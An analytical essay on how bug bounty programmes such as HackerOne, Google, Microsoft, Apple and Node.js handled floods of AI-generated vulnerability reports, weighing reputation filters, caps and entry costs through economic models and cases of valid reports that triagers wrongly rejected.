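HackerOne's reputation score is a running total that starts at 100 points and changes as vendors close the reporter's reports. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payments. A reporter can therefore build up a high total by sending many reports, even if most of them are poor.

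Signal corrects for this by averaging reputation over a reporter's reports. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines it using only the reports' closing states, so it runs from −10 to 7. In the company's example, Alice and Bob each have 141 reputation points, but Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09 because Alice is right more often.

A vendor can set a minimum Signal for its programme, calculated from the reporter's last 365 days. HackerOne doesn't say what accuracy each setting demands, but the points make it easy to work out. If a share v of someone's counted reports are resolved, at +7 points each, and the rest are not applicable, at −5, then

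Signal = 7v − 5(1 − v) = 12v − 5.

| Minimum Signal | HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* on the setting | Share that must be right, if the rest are not applicable | If the rest are spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | Excludes only consistently negative records | 33% | 53% |
| 0.0 | Long-standing default | 42% | 59% |
| 1.0 | Formerly called "Strict" | 50% | 65% |
| 3.0 | Only a minority score higher | 67% | 76% |

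Duplicates, informative reports and reports that senders close themselves don't count toward Signal. Somebody with two resolved reports, two closed as not applicable and fifty closed as informative still has a Signal of 1.0, even though those fifty reports took up triagers' time. A vendor can make such reports count by closing them as not applicable instead. GitHub, which runs its own bounty, warns in *Raising the bar* that it will do this with reports in its published ineligible categories.

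People below a programme's minimum can usually still send a few trial reports. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* allows three, shared across every programme whose minimum the person doesn't meet. If a vendor accepts any of that person's reports, on any programme, the allowance returns to three. If a trial report duplicates an accepted one that was not yet public, the person gets one trial back. Otherwise the person waits 90 days after using the third.

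Track-record filters don't work if people can start again under another name, as curl's banned reporters did. HackerOne has therefore required proof of identity for its paid programmes since the third quarter of 2026, though not for disclosure programmes. Bugcrowd requires it after ten invalid reports, and may suspend an account for 30 days after ten consecutive invalid reports from unchecked automation. Bugcrowd also limits how many reports new researchers can submit, according to its *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*.

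Track records can also determine who gets an answer first. Bugcrowd used to order its queue by severity alone, but now lets reporters with an accurate, consistent history skip ahead. It keeps the exact criteria secret. HackerOne changed its queue in 2026 to favour reporters with strong records.

### Did scoring reporters work?

HackerOne's early results look good. After the company introduced a reputation system, clear signal rose from 14% to 20% of reports, and nominal signal from 33% to 41%. Three months later, it limited how many reports people with low reputations could send. Clear signal then rose to 23%, while nominal signal stayed at 41%.

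HackerOne measured its own product here without a comparison group. The new scores may also have changed how vendors used the labels. Once reporters lost five points for a "not applicable" report, a considerate vendor had a reason to choose a milder label. That could explain some of the rise in nominal signal, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in resolved reports, since a vendor has to fix something to resolve a report.

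New customers might explain part of that rise. HackerOne was growing quickly, and Laszka and colleagues cite research showing that reporters move to newly launched programmes because bugs there are easier to find. Scoring reporters probably helped, but HackerOne's figures don't show how much.

The company also found that a tenth of reporters produced half of the 28% noise. Barring all of them would have reduced noise only to about 16%, even if none of them had ever sent a useful report. HackerOne would also have had to identify them in advance, which is difficult. Its *Introducing Reputation* says that many poor reporters improve with each failed attempt, so their past performance is an unreliable guide to their next report.

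The finding that the top tenth of reporters by reputation supplied 80% of valid vulnerabilities has a similar problem. Reporters earn reputation by supplying valid vulnerabilities, so those who supplied the most were bound to rank near the top. The finding does not show that a filter would have identified them beforehand.

Laszka and colleagues credit Signal minimums and the updated rate limiter with reducing invalid reports to about 25%. But according to the HackerOne post they cite, noise was still at 28% when HackerOne introduced those two measures, so the figure doesn't show whether the measures worked.

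### When a doubtful report is worth sending

Someone who cares only about money should submit a report when the chance of acceptance times the reward exceeds the cost of producing the report plus any expected penalty. If the reward is $500 and there is no penalty, a report that takes $100 worth of work needs a 20% chance of acceptance, but one that an AI tool produces for $1 needs only a 0.2% chance.

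Suppose such a person sends 1,000 reports at a cost of $1 each, and vendors accept one in 200. The five rewards bring in $2,500, for a profit of $1,500. Triagers have to refute the other 995 reports, which at an hour each would take one person about six months of full-time work.

Lower rewards do little to stop this. If a report costs $1 to produce, the vendor would have to cut the reward to $5 to bring the chance of payment that makes it worth sending back up to 20%, and $5 would hardly interest anyone with a real finding. After the changes in GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026), the company's public programme pays from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. A $1 report claiming a critical flaw is then worth sending at a one-in-10,000 chance of being paid.

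A penalty for being wrong is more promising. If a rejected report costs the sender F, it is worth sending only when

p × reward > cost + (1 − p) × F,

where p is the chance of acceptance. With a $500 reward and a $1 report, F has to be about $124 to restore the 20% requirement. An established reporter might value lost reputation at that much, because a good record brings invitations to private programmes. Somebody with a throwaway account would lose nothing.

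Vendors can also make false reports harder to produce. GitHub now expects a working proof of concept that demonstrates the harm. People who have found a real flaw will often have one already, while people who haven't must build something that appears to work. This is a better filter than a flat fee because most of the extra work falls on people whose reports are wrong, but it depends on triagers spotting fakes like the invented debugger session sent to curl.

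All these calculations assume that a rejected report earns its sender nothing, but Bugcrowd's investigation suggests that some senders benefit from rejections. It linked some of the offending accounts to security firms that sent sparse reports from several accounts and appeared to use Bugcrowd's verdicts as free labels for training AI systems to recognize valid findings. Because a rejection is also useful training data, such a firm gains from submitting whenever the verdict is worth more than the time and money spent on the report, however unlikely acceptance is.

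### Who pays for checking?

Reporters also choose how carefully to check a finding before they send it. Laszka and colleagues built their model around that choice. In it, a reporter spends some time looking for possible flaws and some time checking them. Let D be the number of possible flaws found, Φ the share that are real, and I the number the reporter checks. The reporter discards the ones that checking shows to be false and submits everything else, so

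valid reports = ΦD
invalid reports = (1 − Φ)(D − I).

Reporters who check their findings before submitting them send fewer invalid reports but the same number of valid ones. The organisation pays a bounty for each valid report, so checking takes time without increasing the reporter's earnings. A reporter who wants to maximise earnings therefore does no checking, however large the bounty. The organisation has to process every report, so all the work of sorting out the invalid ones falls to it.

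The model leaves out the effort of submitting a report. That simplification is more accurate in 2026 than it was in 2016, when a person still had to write the report.

A minimum accuracy, such as a Signal requirement, makes the reporter do some of the checking. To reach an accuracy of α, a reporter has to check a fraction

(α − Φ) ÷ (α(1 − Φ))

of the possible flaws. If one in five is real and the programme demands 50%, the fraction is three quarters. Out of 100 possible flaws, the reporter checks 75, discards 60, and submits 20 real flaws with 20 false ones. The extra work makes each real flaw less profitable, so the reporter also spends less time looking for flaws. The organisation gets fewer invalid reports, but fewer valid ones too.

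The paper compares this with a cap on the number of reports and with a third policy, which it proposes and calls a validation reward. In the version it analyses, the organisation raises bounties and deducts an amount for each invalid report. Reporters keep checking their reports until another hour would save them less in deductions than the hour is worth.

| Policy | Gain to the organisation, identical reporters | Gain when some reporters are worse at checking |
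|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Cap on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction per invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The percentages come from invented parameters and shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but the reasons for the ranking are more useful. A minimum accuracy requirement holds everyone to the same standard, so people who are slow at checking waste effort or give up. A deduction lets each person decide how much checking is worthwhile. With the paper's parameters, good checkers start checking once the deduction exceeds about 6% of the organisation's cost of processing a report, while poor checkers start only above 50%. The cap does worst because it works only within a narrow range, above which it has no effect and below which it suppresses real findings.

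An organisation can only deduct from money it owes, so the deduction can't be applied to someone who has never had a report accepted. Penalising that person would require a deposit, which is close to the refundable entry fee that Stenberg rejected for curl. Laszka and colleagues themselves dismiss an older proposal to charge reporters for processing, because it would keep many people out.

The model also assumes that triagers are always right. If they sometimes reject real flaws, a deduction also penalizes accurate reporters, who can't prevent it by checking more carefully.

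### Node.js and the Internet Bug Bounty

Node.js, a widely used open-source system for running JavaScript on servers, tried a Signal threshold in early 2026. Node.js's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says the project received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its volunteers could handle. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* puts the usual number at six or seven a month. Node.js's volume looked flat in HackerOne's quarterly comparison with curl, possibly because the surge came too late to show.

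Node.js required a Signal of 1.0, which meant that about half of a person's counted reports had to be right. It initially exempted newcomers, who had no Signal yet. On 19 February it ended the exemption and told newcomers to contact the security team through Slack. Node.js gives no reason, but under the exemption people could easily get around the threshold by opening a new account.

Node.js published no figures from before and after it introduced its threshold, so the case shows what an overloaded project will try but not whether it works. Even with figures, the threshold's effect would be hard to judge, because the project's rewards stopped only weeks later.

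Those rewards came from the Internet Bug Bounty, which had also paid curl's reporters. On 27 March 2026 the fund stopped taking new submissions. It gave 80% of each award to the person who found the flaw and 20% to the project that fixed it. HackerOne (2026) attributed the pause to AI-assisted research, which it said was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the fund had awarded more than $1.5 million. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says the project would keep accepting reports on HackerOne but had no money of its own for rewards.

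The fund is a clear example of the problem in Laszka and colleagues' model, because one party paid the bounty and another checked the reports. It accepted a flaw only after the maintainers had confirmed it, fixed it and published an advisory. The maintainers earned nothing for refuting false reports. On a $500 award, the project's share was $100. If only one report in twenty was valid, as at curl in 2025, the project earned $5 per report the maintainers had to read.

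This was an almost perfect filter for the fund, since nobody could claim an award for a flaw the maintainers had rejected. The fund paused anyway because, it said, there were too many real flaws, a problem no track-record filter can solve.

The pause is weak evidence on whether rewards attract bad reports. By the payoff calculation, people who write reports only for money should have left. But finders could still get public credit, and curl's reports had increased after its rewards ended. Node.js had also just shut out newcomers, so any fall in its reports could have come from that or from the pause.

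### The case for newcomers

A capable person's first report is as true as their fiftieth, but a track-record filter treats it the same as a careless stranger's. Excluding capable newcomers may leave more flaws unreported than their number would lead one to expect, because different people find different flaws. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No one found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time.

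HackerOne's chief executive replies to this objection in Sprague (2026), *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*. She accepts that people with weaker records now wait longer, but argues that a good finding shouldn't wait behind a hundred automated guesses. She considers this fair if people earn Signal through the quality of their reports, so that a talented newcomer rises quickly. She adds that people must be able to see their score, rebuild it, and not lose it because a report was closed unfairly.

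Trial reports partly meet her conditions. A newcomer who is right half the time has a seven-in-eight chance that vendors will accept at least one of three reports, which restores the full allowance. For someone right 30% of the time, the chance is still about two in three. Newcomers who find ordinary bugs do worse, because a report closed as informative uses up a trial and returns nothing. More than two fifths of the reports curl received in 2026 described ordinary bugs.

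Reporters find it harder to rise quickly where a programme refuses trial reports or, like Node.js, doesn't accept reports from people without a Signal. HackerOne calculates Signal only after more than three of a person's reports have closed, so someone could send three excellent reports elsewhere and still be unable to submit a fourth to Node.js. An invalid report can close within a day, but a valid one normally stays open until the vendor has fixed the flaw, which takes 62 days on average across the platform.

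A first score also depends partly on luck. To reach 1.0 after four counted reports, a person needs at least two to be right. About 18% of people who are right 60% of the time will fall short, and about 18% of people who are right only 20% of the time will reach it.

Triagers' mistakes carry over into a reporter's Signal, which is calculated as if every verdict were correct. A reporter who is right 60% of the time should have a long-run Signal of 2.2. If triagers wrongly close one in five of that person's real findings as not applicable, it falls to about 0.8, below Node.js's minimum. Each false rejection therefore dismisses a real flaw and also makes the reporter's next finding less likely to be read.

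Nobody knows how many real flaws these filters keep out, because reports that are never sent can't be judged. HackerOne could get a fair estimate from trial reports from people below the threshold. If vendors accept these nearly as often as reports from people above it, the threshold is keeping out good reporters. The validity figures HackerOne released in 2026 don't separate the two groups.

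## Microsoft, Google and Apple: vendor queues under AI-written reports

Microsoft, Google and Apple each judge reports about their own products, write the fixes and pay the rewards, so false reports and missed flaws both harm them. In 2026, Microsoft added automation, Google demanded stronger proof and later stopped taking one class of report, and Apple limited how many reports a person could have open at once.

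### Microsoft: a better ratio and more work

Joe Miller described Microsoft's queue in a talk at Offensive AI Con in 2026, and Ellis, who was in the audience, passed on some of the numbers. Submissions had risen tenfold, to about 10,000 a month. The share that needed no fix had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%.

At a rate of 24%, Microsoft receives 2,400 reports a month with nothing to fix. An engineer needs at least an hour to disprove each one, so disproving them all takes at least 2,400 hours, which is full-time work for about fifteen engineers. Before the rise, the company received about 1,000 reports a month. Even if all of them had been baseless, disproving them at an hour each would have taken about 1,000 hours.

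The hours lost to baseless reports are

number of reports × share with nothing to fix × hours to disprove one.

If the number of reports grows tenfold, the share that are baseless has to fall to a tenth of its old level to keep the hours spent on them steady. A fall from 42% to 24% offsets only a 75% increase in reports. If volume has grown by more than that since the share peaked, engineers now spend more time on baseless reports than they did then.

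The remaining 76% are not all vulnerabilities. They include ordinary bugs, which also need fixing, and may include duplicates, so the figure is not comparable with curl's confirmed rate or the 25% that HackerOne reported. Those 7,600 reports also take time to reproduce, rate and fix.

The share may have fallen because reporters started using better tools, as they did at curl in the same year, so the drop doesn't show that Microsoft's triagers got better.

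Miller's numbers are second-hand, but they roughly fit what Microsoft has published. In April 2026, the company's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* reported "thousands" of reports a year from its own engineers and outsiders, which sounds like the old rate of about 12,000 a year rather than the new one of 120,000. Microsoft said it was adding automation to check whether reports were sound and how severe the flaws were, with human developers still involved. It also expected its own use of AI to find more vulnerabilities, which adds to the workload.

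Ellis thinks Microsoft can be franker than most because it runs the whole process itself. A bug bounty platform triages for customers it can't name and has a commercial interest in every statistic. He says few vendors have the data or the willingness to admit that nearly half of the reports they received amounted to nothing.

### Google: stronger proof, then a closed door

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program pays for reports of flaws in software that Google gives away, such as the programming language Go. It began in 2022 and offers rewards of $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that the program paid a little over $327,000 in 2025, about 2% of the $17.1 million that Google paid researchers that year.

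In March 2026 Google said it would require "higher-quality proof" in some of the programme's tiers, such as a patch that the project had merged or a crash reproduced in OSS-Fuzz. Somebody who found a flaw with AI could still report it if they supplied that proof. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) quotes this statement but opens with the much broader claim that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions. Google was also contributing, with Anthropic, Microsoft and others, to a $12.5 million fund that would give open-source maintainers AI tools for handling reports.

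OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that runs open-source programs on large numbers of generated inputs to detect crashes. If it reproduces a claimed crash, the first part of triage has been automated. A merged patch means the project's maintainers have read the code and agreed to change it. Neither proves the flaw is a vulnerability, because maintainers often merge patches for ordinary bugs, and a fuzzer can pass a function input that no real application would.

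That gap mattered because invented flaws were only part of Google's problem. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes two kinds of bad report that Google complained about in March. Some gave hallucinated accounts of how to trigger a vulnerability. Others identified real coding mistakes, including buffer overflows, that an attacker could not reach or that hardly mattered. Requiring reproduction should stop most of the hallucinated reports but fewer of the reports of harmless mistakes. Google also stopped paying for some lower-tier vulnerabilities, which addresses the harmless mistakes more directly.

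Later that spring Google went further with Chrome. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it asked for concise reports containing "only a reproducer" and the files needed to check and route the bug. Google's reasons were that AI had made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix. CERT/CC's analysts, by contrast, count specific detail in a report's favour when they can't confirm a flaw directly.

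Google shifted its rewards towards findings that are hard to fake. It changed the base reward for a memory-safety bug in Chrome to $500, with more for bugs that an attacker can reach and exploit. It also raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, and it expected its total payments to grow in 2026.

Google's open-source programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation, a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google would still judge reports it had already received and accept new ones about supply-chain problems, such as insecure repository settings. Some flaws affecting Google Cloud could go to a separate programme. Poireault describes a suspension until 2027, but Google promised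 only an update in the first quarter of that year, not a reopening.

Google called the vast majority of reports invalid, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were slop. At curl, about 84% of the reports in 2026 were not vulnerabilities, although slop had practically disappeared and many of the reports described ordinary bugs. Google could have received a similar mixture. Its reports could also have been much worse than curl's, since it was still paying for them. Google gave no counts that would show which was the case.

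The March rule evidently did not solve the problem, but six months of a rule that covered only certain tiers is a poor test of proof requirements in general. A triager also still has to open a report to check that the proof is there and genuine.

Valid findings were also adding to the load. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, said that vulnerabilities found by AI inside and outside Google had left the company "completely overwhelmed", and that this was affecting Android's security fixes. That is an outsider's view, but Keverenge notes that one of Google's own AI agents, PageBreak, had found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications.

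### Apple: a finding that no triager saw

Apple accepts flaws found with AI if a person has validated them. In its bounty guidelines, Apple asks for a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, or at least a numbered list of steps that reproduce the issue. It rules out theoretical issues and "issues discovered by AI without proper validation". If someone keeps sending such reports, Apple may stop processing their submissions for 180 days, and after more than two of these pauses it may remove them permanently.

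In June 2026 Apple also capped the number of reports each researcher could have open. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, says Apple has not disclosed the cap's size. Researchers who reach it reportedly wait 30 days before they can file again, though they can ask for more capacity.

Bynario, a seven-person security firm in Milan, reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. When it tried to file five of them that summer, Apple's quota blocked it.

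One of the five was a serious flaw in Screen Sharing, the macOS feature for viewing and controlling a Mac from another computer. It affected Macs that still allowed an old kind of password login. Someone who logged in that way could read protected files and then run commands with full control of the machine. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) gives an estimated black-market price of $100,000 to $200,000.

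In *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported*, Fadilpašić (2026) blamed the flood of low-quality AI-written reports for the flaw going unreported. It did go unreported for a while, but Apple then contacted Bynario, and investigated and fixed the flaw as CVE-2026-43760. Apple's advisory credits Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, and two other researchers. If the other two found the flaw independently, Apple might have learned of it without Bynario.

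Nobody at Apple had judged the report, so this was not a false rejection. People using Screen Sharing were in the same danger as if a triager had wrongly dismissed it, but more skilful triagers would not have helped, and Bynario had no verdict to appeal. A wrongly closed report at least stays in the vendor's records, where an engineer may rediscover it when somebody else reports the same flaw, as sometimes happens at GitLab. A refused report does not affect the vendor's confirmed rate or its measured accuracy, however good the finding was.

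A cap on open reports may also restrict accurate reporters the most. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days, and a vendor can usually dismiss a bad report faster than it can fix a real flaw. Suppose the cap were five, fixes took 60 days and rejections took three. Someone whose findings were all real could file about one report every twelve days, while someone whose findings were all false could file more than one a day until Apple's 180-day pause took effect. This holds only if Apple counts a confirmed report as open until the fix is released and rejects bad reports quickly.

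Bynario's experience isn't enough to tell whether the cap does more harm than good. To Apple, a burst of AI-generated findings from one small firm looked just like the kind of submission the cap was meant to control. Most of the 50 findings were only potential flaws. The public knows about the blocked report because Bynario told the *Financial Times*, but the bad reports that the cap kept out got no news coverage.

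### When do entry costs pay?

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, analyze how such rules affect a vendor's costs. They treat proof requirements, deposits, identity checks and caps all as a cost that researchers must bear to take part. Attackers don't bear it because they don't need to submit anything.

In the model, which extends an earlier one by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, a vendor posts a bounty for severe flaws. Researchers decide whether to join based on the bounty and the entry cost. Those who join race attackers to find the same flaws. The vendor pays a bounty if a researcher finds a flaw first, and suffers a breach if an attacker does.

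A researcher who puts in effort α expects to gain

K × P × (bounty + reputation) − ½wα²,

where K is the chance that a severe flaw is still in the software, P is the chance of finding it first, and w sets how costly the effort is. Each additional researcher lowers P for the others. People therefore keep joining until the expected gain has dropped to the entry cost, c. If the vendor or platform raises c, some of them leave.

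Those who stay have fewer rivals and search harder. In equilibrium each person's effort is √(2c/w), which rises with the entry cost, but the extra effort doesn't make up for the people who have left.

In the main numerical example, c rises from 0.1285 to 0.175, and the number of researchers, which the model allows to be fractional, falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Each remaining researcher works about 17% harder, but their combined effort drops by 60%. The ten attackers carry on as before and reach about 41% more of the severe flaws first.

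The vendor loses about 3.6 units from the additional breaches and saves about 2.4 on bounties. Before triage, then, its costs have gone up by 1.18. It also has fewer reports to process. Oyama and colleagues assume that the triage bill is the researchers' combined effort multiplied by a burden β, so the overall change in cost is

1.18 − 5.58β.

| Triage burden β | Vendor's cost at the low entry cost | At the high entry cost | Change |
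|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.80 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The vendor breaks even at a β of about 0.211. Below that, its savings on triage and bounties don't cover its added losses to attackers. Above it, the triage savings outweigh the losses from the extra breaches. Vendors can't look up their own β, because it combines the cost of processing a report with how many reports a given amount of searching produces. The existence of a threshold is more informative than its value, since Oyama and colleagues found one in all fourteen sets of parameters they tried.

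The threshold rises with the cost of a breach. When a breach costs 10 units instead of 30, the entry cost becomes worthwhile at a β of 0.118. When a breach costs 100 units, the threshold is 0.849, but at that level the higher entry cost has already driven every researcher away. Companies like Apple and Google presumably have among the most to lose from a breach, because their software runs on a great many devices.

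All of this applies to a vendor that keeps its bounty fixed. In the main example, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the entry cost, because it could reduce the number of researchers more cheaply by paying them less. But that argument depends on bounties controlling the number of reports, and curl's reports increased after it stopped paying altogether. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the surge followed the spread of AI tools, not any change in rewards.

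A platform might also miss the damage, because average earnings and success rates per researcher improve while the vendor becomes less safe. In the example, each remaining researcher's chance of being first to a given flaw rises from 1.69% to 2.30%. The rise in HackerOne's signal after its early reforms could not have ruled out such damage.

The model's main weakness is that it contains no low-quality reports. Every report comes from an expert searching in earnest and costs the same to process. Vendors introduced these rules to keep out junk, so the model leaves out the rules' main benefit. At a β of 0.20, where the vendor loses only 0.06 units, even a tiny saving on junk would make the entry cost worthwhile. Oyama and colleagues say settling the question would take a model with a separate flow of spam.

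The harm to coverage may be overstated too. Attackers win most of the races in the main example, but in practice they exploit only a few per cent of disclosed vulnerabilities. With more plausible odds, the threshold drops to between 0.03 and 0.20, and entry costs look better. The model also assumes that attackers and researchers hunt for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND Corporation research that found the chance of two parties having found the same flaw was under 1% after 90 days and about 40% after fourteen years. A flaw is therefore probably less dangerous if it goes unreported for a month than for a decade.

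Vendors could check part of this in their own records. A rule has helped if it saves more than the cost of one breach multiplied by the number of valid severe reports it has driven away, because attackers can at most exploit every lost finding. Suppose a breach costs $1 million and a rule drives away two such reports a year. Annual savings above $2 million would prove the rule worthwhile, but smaller savings wouldn't settle the question. The drop in reports is easier to detect than the rise in breaches, requiring about 13 events rather than about 112 in the main example.

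### Should vendors limit who may report?

Ellis accepts limits on entry as a stopgap but thinks they are the wrong long-term answer. "If someone finds a vulnerability, they've found a vulnerability", he writes, and the risk exists whether or not the vendor has time to read the report. He sees the problem in the middle of the process, where vendors sort and judge reports. He would improve poor submissions by educating researchers and giving them better tools. He also takes some of the blame for the present mess because he helped build an industry that competed on the volume of reports.

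Apple answers that investigating ineligible reports can keep it from acting quickly on serious flaws, and Google gave much the same reason for its proof rule in March. Accepting reports from everyone doesn't guarantee that a given report will be read. If a vendor receives 10,000 reports a month and can judge 5,000, it has 30,000 waiting after half a year. If it handles them in order, a new report would then wait six months, far longer than Apple's 30 days.

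When a vendor can't read every report, some real flaws will have to wait. Which ones wait depends on the number of reports the sender already has open under a cap, and on the sender's record under a Signal threshold, but in neither case on the finding itself. Ticong suggests that Apple could speed up reports that are easy to reproduce or that come from people with good records, which would at least make the evidence part of the decision.

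Some platforms charge people to have a report reviewed. Cantina, for instance, takes a deposit and refunds it if the report was wrong but sent in good faith. A deposit should deter careless reporters more than careful ones, provided triagers can recognise good faith.

Apple's guidelines describe a better approach, called Target Flags. Apple plants pieces of data that a person can obtain only by breaking the protection around them. It will process a report that captures the right flag even from somebody whose submissions it has paused. A triager can check such a report quickly, without considering the reporter's reputation. But Apple offers flags only for certain categories of attack, and they work best where success has an obvious technical definition. It would be hard to plant one that settles whether an odd behaviour in Watcher is a flaw at all.

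Elsewhere vendors must rely on triagers to reject bad reports. Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter which removes only worthless reports is better than any entry cost, because it saves the same work without driving away people who find real flaws. Triagers' mistakes undermine that advantage. If they wrongly close one in five reports of real flaws, a $500 bounty is worth an average of $400 to someone who finds one, and the errors discourage people from looking just as much as a $100 fee would.

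## Valid reports that triagers rejected

Vendors rarely announce that their triagers dismissed a real flaw. The public usually finds out because the reporter kept objecting until the vendor fixed the flaw or admitted the mistake. In a few cases both the reporter's account and the vendor's reply are public, so readers can see where the triagers went wrong. Triagers did read these reports, unlike the report of the macOS flaw, which Apple's quota blocked.

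### Facebook and the link that wouldn't open

In 2013 Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian researcher, told Facebook that he could post on any user's page, even a stranger's. As evidence he sent a link to a post he had made on another user's page. A member of the security team clicked the link, got an error message and told him it was not a bug, according to Tech.co's *Facebook Denies White Hat Payment to Loyal Member*. Shreateh then posted on Mark Zuckerberg's page, and Facebook quickly fixed the flaw.

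The triager was wrong about whether the behaviour occurred. One broken link is poor evidence that a post doesn't exist, since people can hide their pages from strangers. But Shreateh's report also lacked detail. In *Facebook admits mistakes, but still won’t pay out to researcher*, Cluley quotes Joe Sullivan, then Facebook's chief security officer, as saying that "the absence of detail made it look like yet another misrouted user report".

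Sullivan also said that Facebook received hundreds of reports a day, of which a tiny percentage were real, and that "as a result" his team had been too hasty (Softpedia, *The security researcher tried to submit a vulnerability via the proper channels*). A triager who expects nearly every report to be wrong has little reason to ask for more detail when a report is vague. Facebook promised to tell reporters more clearly what it needed to confirm a bug, but it refused to pay Shreateh because he had tested the flaw on real users when he could have used test accounts.

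### Steam: reproduced, then closed again

In 2019, Vasily Kravets found that the Windows version of Steam, Valve's game store, let any program take full control of the computer it ran on. He reported this through HackerOne on 15 June and attached a program that opened a command line with the highest privileges Windows has. His account, published by Advanced Monitoring as *Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day*, gives the dates of what followed.

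A HackerOne triager closed the report the next day as not applicable, citing a rule against attacks that require placing files in arbitrary locations on the user's disk. Kravets replied that his attack did nothing with files. HackerOne reopened the report, and a second triager tried the attack, confirmed it on 2 July and passed the report on. On 20 July a third triager closed it again for the original reason, adding that the attack required physical access to the device.

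Kravets published the flaw on 7 August. Valve released a fix within a week, but another researcher soon got around it. Valve also banned Kravets from its programme, so he published a second flaw. Valve called the rejection a mistake only after that. By 27 August it had changed its rules, lifted the ban and paid him, as he describes in Advanced Monitoring's *One more Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day*.

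Valve said it meant to exclude only reports in which Steam launches, with the user's ordinary rights, malware that is already on the machine. According to its statement in MCV's *Valve admits it made 'a mistake' ignoring reported security flaws*, someone misread the rules and also excluded a more serious attack, in which the malware gains rights it didn't have. It isn't clear who misread them. Kravets heard only from HackerOne, but HackerOne told him that Valve had judged the report not applicable.

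The attack demonstrably worked, so the mistake was about whether it counted as a security flaw. Another researcher, Matt Nelson, had reported the same flaw in June and was also rejected as out of scope, according to Computing's *Valve admits mistake in rejecting zero-day vulnerability report by security researcher*. A second matching verdict would normally add confidence in the first, but not if both came from the same misreading of the rules.

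### Zendesk: a rule about causes

Zendesk makes software that companies use to answer customers' emails. In 2024 a 15-year-old who gives his name as Daniel reported that an outsider could read other people's support tickets. If the outsider sent an email that appeared to come from the customer and copied in their own address, Zendesk would add the outsider to the conversation.

HackerOne handled Zendesk's reports, and its triager rejected this one because the programme excluded "SPF, DKIM, DMARC issues". SPF, DKIM and DMARC are standards that mail servers use to check whether a sender is genuine. Daniel asked for somebody at Zendesk to look at the report, and a HackerOne mediator replied. Plugin Vulnerabilities' *Mess Involving WordPress Partner HackerOne Highlights a Major Problem* (2024) reprints the reply. The mediator agreed that unauthorised access to tickets was "a serious matter",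 but reasoned that the root cause was a faked email, which the policy excluded. The mediator added that programmes have to draw clear lines "to manage expectations and workload". The report stayed closed as informative.

The mediator understood both the flaw and its consequences, and still gave the wrong verdict. Excluding weak sender checks makes sense when a reporter has shown only that fake emails get through, but Daniel had shown that a fake email gave access to private correspondence. The mediator applied the exclusion because of the flaw's cause, regardless of its effect. The "informative" label was also odd, because the copy of Zendesk's policy on FireBounty, a site that collects such policies, reserves it for valid findings with an acceptable risk and says out-of-scope reports should be closed as "not applicable".

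Daniel then found that the flaw could also get him into companies' internal Slack workspaces, and he spent about a week warning companies individually. Some of them complained to Zendesk, which then asked him for the details and told him to keep the matter confidential. Zendesk fixed the flaw on 2 July 2024. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-49193* (2024), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives it a severity of 7.5, which is high. The entry describes only the reading of tickets, so the score doesn't depend on the Slack attack that Daniel discovered after the rejection.

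In its public reply, Zendesk wrote that it had "identified a vulnerability through our bug bounty program" and did not mention the rejection. It withheld the reward because Daniel had contacted third parties before the fix. Bug bounty programmes normally forbid this, but he contacted them only after HackerOne had turned him down twice, and Zendesk reopened the matter only after the companies complained. The companies he warned paid him more than $50,000.

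### Leaked keys and the wrong kind of proof

GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys in public code, worked with Google researchers to match leaked private keys to the websites that used them. Anyone with a website's private key can impersonate the site if they can also intercept traffic between it and its visitors. GitGuardian made nine of its reports through bug bounty programmes.

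According to GitGuardian's *Your Secrets Need a VDP, Not Just a Bug Bounty*, triagers asked for a proof of concept every time. They closed most of the reports as informative, and the site owners did not revoke the certificates. GitGuardian's *Certificates Exposed* says only that three programmes asked for proof, so the demand may not have been universal. To provide proof, GitGuardian would have had to decrypt real visitors' traffic or impersonate a live website, which could have had severe legal consequences.

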